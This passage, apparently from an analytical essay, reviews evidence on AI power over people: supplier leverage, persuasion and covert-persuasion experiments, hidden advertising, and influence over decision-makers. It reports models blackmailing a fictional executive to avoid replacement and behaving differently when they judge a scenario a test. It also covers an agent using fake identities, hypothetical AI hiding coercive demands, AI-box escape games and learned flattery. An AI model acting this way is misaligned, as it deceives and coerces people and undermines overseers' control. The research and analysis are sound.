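The experiments show that AI systems can coordinate without communicating, so a customer with several AI suppliers may still lack a good outside option. They are weaker evidence about power over people, because a high price makes customers pay more without directing what they do, and the sellers were following instructions to make money for their firms. To use high prices as leverage, the sellers would have to offer a lower price on the condition that the customer did something else in return.

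### Personal agents

People can switch chatbots in a few minutes. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that personal agents will be much harder to leave. An agent that books travel, answers email and pays bills has learned its owner's preferences and has access to her accounts. A new agent would have to learn those preferences and be given access again, and the owner may also have grown fond of the old one.

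Large companies can add to the difficulty by bundling agents with products people already use, as Google does with Gemini and its Android phones, and by restricting competitors' access to those products. Von Thun's argument is a prediction, and he acknowledges that the market for agents is still competitive. He wants governments to act now, for example by requiring companies to make it easy to switch agents.

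The strongest leverage may be over businesses rather than the AI agents' users. Suppose 40 per cent of a hotel's guests book through one company's agents. If the agents stop recommending the hotel, it loses up to 40 per cent of its bookings, so it would probably pay a large commission to keep being recommended. The guests would hardly notice the change and would have no reason to object, because the agents would still find them somewhere similar to stay.

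Agents could also reduce dependence. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes agents that negotiate, cancel subscriptions and buy things for consumers. A person who would never spend an afternoon comparing insurers might let an agent compare fifty of them every month. The insurers would have less leverage over her because she would know her best alternative and could switch to it without effort. Similarly, switching services might cost a hospital $0.5 million instead of $3 million if an AI system could transfer its records and test the new service.

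How much consumers gain depends on whether the agents bargain in their interest. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on how online platforms and sellers can independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so that buyers lose money even though nobody agreed to cheat them. In Anthropic's trial marketplace, people could not tell whether their agent had bargained better or worse than others.

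An agent may also replace many small dependencies with one large one. A woman whose agent lets her leave any insurer in a minute may find it very hard to leave the agent. She is better off only if she can switch agents too, or if the agent's maker has little to gain by exploiting her.

### Whether the AI or its owner holds the lever

In most of these examples, a company has the leverage and the AI system is its product. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes a future where AI companies could harm firms they disliked, or whole countries, by denying them access to critical applications. He compares this to a national strike. To do this, the leading companies would need lasting protection from competitors, which they might not have if others could catch up cheaply. He is mainly concerned with who would control the people who control the AI.

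In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar similarly worries that if AI systems replaced most workers, a few people who controlled the best systems could have most of the power to get things done. She imagines a company called Apex whose AI systems draft proposals for a government council and subtly favour the company's interests, so its executives get what they want. She also mentions *secret loyalties*, in which someone builds an AI system that appears to serve its users but secretly serves a person or small group.

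These dangers are serious, but they come from people using AI against other people. An AI system has leverage of its own only if it can withhold the service without its owner's permission and the owner cannot quickly restore it.

Suppose the model behind the hospital's service refuses to read scans unless the hospital meets a demand. The company shuts it down and brings back last year's model within a week. The older model is worth $9.5 million a year to the hospital, compared with $10 million for the newer one. In the first year, the hospital loses about $0.2 million from the week without service and $0.5 million from using the worse model. The model could therefore extract only about $0.7 million, a seventh of the $5 million the company could extract by threatening to cut off the service for a year. The model's leverage would approach the company's only if the company had no other model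 to use, or if nobody at the company could run the service without the model's help.

This suggests looking at the AI's relationship with its owner as well as the owner's relationship with its customers. By Emerson's rule, the AI has power over the company to the extent that the company depends on it and can't get the same thing elsewhere. If the company depended on the AI enough, the AI could influence the hospital through the company, much as the IMF's largest members can influence a borrower through the IMF.

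The system would also need a purpose of its own. An AI that cut off hospitals to get more computing power for itself, against its owner's wishes, would be making its own threat rather than carrying out one its owner had ordered. The two cases could look the same from outside, so an investigator would have to find out who chose the demand, who benefited from it, and whether the owner could have stopped it.

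Even then, the threat might not be credible. The company would lose the hospital's $4 million fee, which might not matter to the AI, but the AI would risk being replaced or retrained, and it might care about that a great deal. Refusing openly would reveal that it had goals of its own and give every customer a reason to look for another supplier. A system in this position might do better to hide its demand in the company's ordinary business, for instance by advising the sales department to make access to patient data a condition of every new contract. If the managers followed this advice without much thought, the AI would decide how to use leverage that formally belonged to the company, and the hospital would be under the same pressure as if the AI had made the demand openly.

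An AI system's own bargaining position could grow stronger in two ways. First, it could gain a legal right to refuse work, which would probably come with the right to make contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose. It could then bargain over whether to renew a contract. Second, a single model could come into wide use. If its copies ran services for many companies and could coordinate, they could threaten to withdraw more services than any one of those companies could. The pricing experiments offer some evidence that AI systems can coordinate on a price without communicating. Coordinating a refusal to work would be much harder, because each copy would have to disobey its owner and trust the others to do the same.

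## How far AI can change what people believe and do

An AI system that had nothing to withhold from people might still get its way by changing what they believe. If the residents of a town think a new copper mine will be good for them, they will vote for it without any threat or payment. In experiments, current AI systems change people's minds in conversation, often more effectively than human experts do. There is much less evidence that they have this effect outside experiments.

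### Chatbots against champion debaters

The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It covers four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations in total. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them to support it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

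The researchers gave the human side several advantages. The "selected laypeople" were the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

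| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

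The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could have been chance. Limiting the AI's speed and message length made much more difference. At full speed, it wrote messages of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

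Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how many facts it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views. An experiment on conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026), partly supports this. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced people's belief by about 12 points, which was not detectably worse than an AI that was trying to persuade them. But asking the AI to be brief cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation without detectably reducing its effect. That cut was much smaller than Hackenburg's, so it could have caused a loss too small for the experiment to detect.

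Hackenburg's fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch objects that people may decide about fractions of a pound quite differently from how they decide about real donations.

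An experiment with more money at stake had a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT and some with another person, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions. The two results are compatible because Hackenburg's AI was trying to raise money, while ChatGPT was there to advise.

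The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed many of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

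### Experiments on voters

People may hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their views on policy. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, researchers had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in their national election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that a chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. About one in 25 Americans, and about one in ten Canadians and Poles, changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author, pointed out that saying how you will vote isn't the same as voting that way. In the United States, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

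A larger study, published in *Science*, covered more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that the models shifted people's views by about 10 points, and that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a single fixed message. Training a model to persuade increased its effect more than making it bigger did. Tailoring the arguments to each person's attitudes and background, which many people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, made little difference.

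Older studies found a smaller gap between AI and human persuaders. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies in a 2025 meta-analysis and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and language models, as Linch reports. The results varied a lot, mainly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The writer Karthik Tadepalli, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), sees these findings and Hackenburg's as a sign that AI has improved rapidly, from rough equality with humans a couple of years ago to a clear lead now.

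That is plausible, but the studies also compared AI with different kinds of human persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Across 5,267 people and three policies, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos. An AI that persuades people better than a canvasser who is typing may therefore not outperform everything else a campaign can buy. Simon adds that the paper estimates the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but limited, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even if generating text costs little.

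### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in the conversations. An AI trying to influence the public would more likely have to use the conversations people already have with it, which are about things like recipes, spreadsheets and occasionally the news.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that comes closer to this. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave each person a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had ordinary chatbots, and people in the third group then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

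Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. By Dahl's measure, their power over the answer was about 0.01 and 0.21.

The average alone doesn't show why the covert effect was so small. Perhaps the policy rarely came up. The average would be this small if the policy came up with only about 9 per cent of users (0.034 ÷ 0.36) and each of them moved as far as people did in the open conversation. Or it may have come up often, but a few slanted sentences in an answer about something else had little effect. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. A more determined system could raise the topic more often,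 though its users might then notice. This would help if the topic had rarely come up, but not much if slanted sentences don't work.

Kalla concludes that experiments on open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. This seems right for one chatbot talking to one user. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a few companies make the most popular ones. If a shift of 1 percentage point held across 100 million voters, a million of them would change their answer. A slant in that many conversations would also leave a lot of evidence for anyone who compared them.

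### Reaching people who haven't volunteered

Political campaigns have begun to use AI to talk to voters, but so far most voters haven't replied. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million texts before the American midterm elections of November 2026, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or slightly more than one for every hundred texts. Tadepalli mentions a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied.

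Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7 per cent, or 17,000 people, reply. If one in 25 of them changes their intended vote, as in the American part of the *Nature* study, the campaign gains 680 votes. If only a third of the effect lasts a month, about 230 of those votes remain. Even that is probably too high, because most replies to a text message don't lead to anything like a laboratory conversation. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 680 votes might matter in an extremely close election, but they would very rarely matter otherwise.

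Tadepalli treats the midterms as a real-world test of AI persuasion, and thinks the persuasion failed. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly. He argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about 4 points in key races.

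This is fairly weak evidence, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and a large swing to the Democrats for other reasons could have hidden a small effect. The advertisements were also very different from the conversations in Hackenburg's experiments. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, many of them showed scenes too absurd to believe, such as a candidate laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". The result shows that a campaign can spend a lot of money on AI and lose, but it is little evidence of how well a good conversational AI could persuade people.

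Covert foreign campaigns have had trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's first report on them, which Tadepalli cites, covered five influence operations that used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. CNA reports that three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention during the midterms from within their own circles. Investigators are more likely to miss a campaign that succeeds without drawing notice than one that replies to its own posts, so the known cases may understate how effective these operations are. Even so, if AI had made covert influence easy, one would expect at least a few obvious successes by now.

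### Why the laboratory results don't carry over

Simon's explanation is that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The evidence strongly supports him on attention. Kalla's participants changed their views far more after a single conversation about the policy than after eight weeks of ordinary use, and few voters answer a campaign's texts. His claim about existing views is less convincing. Hackenburg's AI won over nearly half of the people who initially opposed a policy, and the AI in Kalla's open conversation also argued against what people already thought. Party loyalty may be harder to change, which would help explain why Americans choosing between Trump and Harris shifted less than Canadians and Poles.

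Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. The point about trust has mixed support. Researchers in the voter studies warned participants that they would be talking to an AI, but the participants' views still shifted. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on their belief in conspiracies.

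Other experiments suggest that warnings do help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot that represented a political campaign. The chatbot had less effect when people were told that its purpose was to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also gave some protection. People may be more suspicious of a campaign with something to gain than of an AI that offers evidence about a conspiracy theory. If so, an AI that people regard as a neutral assistant would be more persuasive than one that openly represents a party.

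Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's skill at persuasion is between that of an average person and an average professional. This is compatible with Hackenburg's results because Linch's definition of persuasion also includes diplomacy, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. For example, an AI could be the best in the world at persuading people during a 14-minute text conversation but poor at getting them to start one.

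Linch also suggests that experiments might understate what AI can do because researchers mostly have to behave ethically. A University of Zurich team acted unethically between November 2024 and March 2025, when it ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes how the accounts took on invented identities and how the team profiled users without their consent. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. After moderators and users objected, Reddit banned the accounts and the team's draft paper disappeared.

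The Reddit experiment is the best evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study. But people who post on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can persuade people who are not already willing to listen. It is also hard to tell how much of the result came from the arguments and how much from the invented life stories.

Fading probably explains part of the gap too. If a voter hears from an AI in May, most of the effect may be gone by November. The voter will also have heard from many other people by then, while in most experiments nobody argues the other side.

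### Persuasion, lies and hidden advertising

How much people changed their minds doesn't show whether an AI persuaded them with reasons or manipulated them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion are likely to use both.

The AI in Hackenburg's policy experiments was mostly persuading, at least in form, because it gave people facts and arguments. But it made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, and few people could check them at that rate. Participants apparently couldn't tell the false claims from the true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought that partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. CBS News reports that the *Science* study also found that chatbots became less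 accurate the harder they tried to persuade. People can inspect a reason and reject it, but this protects them little if they rarely find the errors.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the researchers allowed the AI to lie, it could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People who talked to the AI that argued for the theory rated it as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people who talked to the one that argued against it.

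A later correction could undo the effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the AI much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. These safeguards work well against a person who misuses an honest AI. They protect much less against an AI that is itself trying to deceive people, because the instruction helps only if the AI follows it.

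Covert influence seems to work much better on shopping than on politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had people use a chatbot to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. When the chatbot actively promoted sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, considerably more than when those books merely appeared among the options. Only 17.9 per cent noticed the bias, and only 9.5 per cent did when the chatbot concealed its intent. In a smaller study of 179 people, which its researchers describe in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (The Media Online, 2026), a chatbot worked advertisements into its answers to everyday questions, and most participants didn't realise it was manipulating them.

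The users' situations help explain the contrast with Kalla's result. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book wants a recommendation, has no firm opinion to defend, and decides within minutes. Someone who asks about a spreadsheet and gets a remark about economic policy didn't ask for advice on policy, may already have a firm opinion about it, and has no immediate decision to make. An AI trying to change behaviour covertly would therefore be most effective where people are undecided and act on its answer at once. Many commercial decisions are like this, and so are some decisions inside organisations, where a manager may ask an AI which supplier to use.

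Google DeepMind has run the largest study aimed at manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covered 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, who talked to an AI model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. According to SuanNi's summary, *Can AI Subtly Manipulate Your Decisions?*, using these tactics more often did not reliably make the model more successful, and the effects varied a lot by topic and country. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind releases toolkit to measure AI's harmful manipulation tactics*, a machine-written summary, adds that the model manipulated more when the researchers told it to and was less successful on health.

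If these summaries are right, counting a model's manipulative sentences is a poor way to estimate its power over people. A clumsy model might constantly flatter and frighten its users without influencing them, while a more skilled one might change a decision by misleading them once, as they make it. A test in one field may also reveal little about another. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that the behaviour took place in a controlled laboratory setting.

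An AI can also influence people without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed an issue aloud with a language model, and their opinions shifted even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. By Dahl's measure, this counts as power over them, intended or not. Such shifts would be a step towards the kind of takeover that depends on an AI's own goals only if they tended to serve those goals.

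### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Most arguments about AI takeover involve a system that plans and acts for itself. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how people might lose control of society to AI that does neither. He imagined tools that work out how to win people over to a given worldview or set of goals. Political and religious groups would use these tools on outsiders, and also on their own members to make them more faithful. Society could split into factions too committed to listen to evidence, and might lose its ability to deal with serious problems, including dangerous AI.

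Kokotajlo thought the internet had, on balance, already made people worse at working out the truth together, and that persuasion could still improve a lot. Some strategies work only after being refined over many attempts on similar people. No human has enough conversations to do this, but an AI with records of millions of conversations might be able to.

One commenter replied that the ideas that spread best after such a change would probably resemble those that already spread well, because a group promoting something bizarre to the public would lose to one promoting something attractive. Kokotajlo answered that technology might change too fast for this to hold, and that attractive ideas need not be good. He later called the word "takeover" in his title a mistake, though he still thought it could fit a case in which followers of an ideology used AI to take over the world. A later post, *Risks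 from AI persuasion*, also left open whether persuasion was a separate threat or just one way AI might go wrong.

Kokotajlo's claim about room for improvement looks more plausible now than when he made it. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing minds by text, and the *Science* study found that training models to persuade makes them better at it. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because a record of which conversations had persuaded people could help someone train a more persuasive model. But tailoring arguments to individuals has added little so far. AI's advantage seems to come from delivering facts quickly, not from the secret strategies that Kokotajlo expected millions of conversations to reveal.

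Kalla's small result is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo than it seems. Kalla's covert chatbot argued against what its users already believed, and had to wait for the subject to come up. The most plausible users of the tool Kokotajlo describes want it to strengthen their beliefs, so they would give it as much attention as it needed, perhaps every day for years. They could also keep renewing an effect that fades within months. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future experiments.

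## Influence over the people who make the decisions

An AI system trying to get a licence for a copper mine could try to persuade the whole town, or just the five people on the licensing board. Persuading the town might take thousands of conversations, most of which residents would refuse. The system needs only three votes on the board, whose members may already use it to summarise applications and draft their questions.

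Mass persuasion has mostly failed because the public pays little attention to it, whereas an adviser already has the decision-maker's attention. It also matters less if the effect fades when persuading a decision-maker, because an official who signs a contract is still bound by it if she later has doubts. But officials and executives are harder to persuade than the public in other respects, because colleagues and rival lobbyists argue the other side and because they may have to explain their decisions later.

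How many people an AI has to sway depends on how an organisation divides up its decisions. Suppose each of five board members has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a proposed mine, independently of the others. The chance of a majority is then about 6 per cent. If the AI raises each member's chance to 50 per cent, the chance of a majority also rises to 50 per cent, but the chance of a unanimous vote is only about 3 per cent. The AI is much more likely to succeed if it needs only one of several people to agree. If any of ten engineers could give it access to a computer, and it has an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each, it has a 65 per cent chance of getting access.

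The worry that a dangerous AI might need to persuade only one person goes back at least to 2002. Yudkowsky disagreed with some people at the time who thought such an AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. He played the AI in two text conversations with volunteers who were sure they would keep it confined, but both let it out. He later played three more games for larger sums of money, won one, lost two and stopped.

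These games, known as the AI-box experiments, are weak evidence about AI. The persuader was human, there were only five games, and the gatekeepers knew that nothing dangerous would escape. Yudkowsky has also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on someone guarding a real AI. At most, the games suggest that people can be wrong about what they would refuse.

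### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The evidence about people who use AI to help make decisions is now much better. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with its coding agent, Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

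*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts had to make, each between two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. They could assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and weight the farms equally or by production. They could also compare the farms' results directly, with adjustments, or compare how much the results had changed over time.

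For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly, to leave the data unchanged, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly favoured the other option.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. Dahl's measure compares influence with no influence, so if the agent's influence was equally strong in both directions, its power over each choice was about half of that, or 0.36.

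Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6 per cent when it agreed. But the agent gave its view first in 77 per cent of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

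The analysts' accounts revealed little of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None guessed that someone had assigned the agent its views.

Even before AI agents existed, people failed to notice outside influence on their judgment. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. A manager who relies on experts to report how much an AI has influenced them may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

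### From small choices to the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending the programme. After adjusting for differences between the analysts, Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated an effect of 17 percentage points (p = 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 without the adjustment. With only 50 people, the trial can't settle whether the agent had a direct effect at this stage.

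But it may have had a large indirect effect. Coin flips decided which view the agent took on each of the four earlier choices, and knowing only those views was enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the mechanism makes sense. The analysts had a target for how much the programme should improve productivity, and their earlier choices affected whether it appeared to meet that target.

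KIberblick lists several limitations. The agent had instructions to take a side, the study used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' professional experience. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started.

A more basic limit is that every option was defensible, so an analyst who accepted the agent's choice made no mistake. TecnoAndroid points out that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's autonomy. By the definitions used so far, the agent was mostly persuading, though it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The trial doesn't show that experts would accept a bad choice from an AI, or one that left them worse off.

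Other experiments suggest that people do accept wrong answers. In July 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked 3,132 people difficult questions and gave some of them deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI (TecnoAndroid also describes their work). People who got the suggestions were much less likely to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

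Employers have good reasons to keep using agents anyway. Eleven analysts chose to do the farm task without AI. Mediafax reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and that six of the eleven made serious errors, compared with three of the fifty. The eleven were less experienced on average, so the comparison isn't fair, but a busy employer may overlook that.

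### One adviser in many offices

An agent can have a leaning that nobody gave it. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If ten consultancies used the same model, a minister might think that ten independent studies had reached the same conclusion. One AI could influence many decision-makers this way without campaigning for anything, though this would help it gain power only if its leanings happened to favour that.

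Someone could also deliberately give an agent a leaning. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents that researchers had given opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. Newer agents may be harder to steer. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), an agent with a pro-immigration prompt found a negative result, and 11 of 20 agents with an anti-immigration prompt arrived at the same analysis as that agent. Such resistance protects a decision-maker from a user with an agenda, but not from the model's existing leaning.

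People seem to keep the larger decisions for themselves, but the smaller ones they leave to an AI can still affect the result. When Anthropic classified the decisions in real Claude Code sessions, it found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. In the analysts' experiment, how to weight the farms looks like a detail of execution, yet it helped determine whether the programme seemed to work.

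Reviewers may also be in a hurry. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. A reviewer with many agents waiting has a reason to approve each request quickly. An AI that wanted something approved might only have to submit it on a busy day.

### Threats and false identities

An AI could also pressure a decision-maker. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported one such attempt. An agent used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, a person who decides which changes go into freely available software, but the maintainer refused.

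Using fake identities is manipulation because it makes one party's view look like the independent agreement of several people, which would be better evidence. Similar pressure has worked when applied more patiently. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used by many Linux systems. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and needed help. There is no sign that an AI was involved, but an AI agent could keep up this kind of campaign without getting bored.

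AI models are known to have blackmailed people only in fictional settings. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by giving each of them access to the email of an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind, and Claude Opus 4 did so in as many as 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 per cent of the time when it said it believed the situation was real, and about 7 per cent when it said it was probably a test.

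These experiments measured whether models would make a threat, but they couldn't measure whether the threat would work, because the executive was fictional. A real executive might give in, or he might confess to his wife and call the IT department, since the threat would give him a strong reason to have the AI shut down.

Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never resort to blackmail in these scenarios. The models have probably become both better behaved and better at recognising a famous test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Only the coaching is plainly an attempt to influence what a person does, and it is much milder than blackmail. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the disappearance of one bad behaviour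 as proof that a model is safe.

### Attachment

People may also do things for an AI because they are fond of it. Their fondness gives the AI some leverage, since it could withdraw its company, and may make them less likely to question what it tells them.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, provide some of the clearest evidence. In 2023 the company behind Replika removed its chatbots' erotic features. Many users reacted as if they had lost someone, and the company soon restored the features for existing customers. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School later examined how companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking for up to 14 times as long. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance, though,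 and some of the tactics made them want to quit the app.

A general-purpose chatbot can inspire the same loyalty. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users, some of whom described the old model as a friend, protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. By Dahl's definition, the users had power over OpenAI. There is no evidence that GPT-4o organised or wanted the protests, but a system that wanted to avoid retirement would have benefited from them in much the same way.

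The campaign only delayed the model's retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. By the company's own count, about one user in a thousand still chose the model each day, too few to keep it running. Its devoted users might have had more influence if they had included the people who decided whether to retire it.

An insider at an AI company can become attached to one of its models. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He invited a lawyer to represent it and took his claims to the press. Google rejected them and dismissed him. LaMDA was far less capable than today's models, yet it persuaded someone whose job was to test it. But Lemoine could not persuade his colleagues, so his belief gave the model no power over Google.

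There is less evidence that attachment makes people obey an AI. Staying in a conversation and signing a petition are small acts, very different from approving a dangerous request at work.

### Manipulation nobody intended

A model can learn to manipulate people even if its developer never wanted it to. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people approve of. If people approve of a flattering lie more than the truth, this training makes the model more likely to tell such lies.

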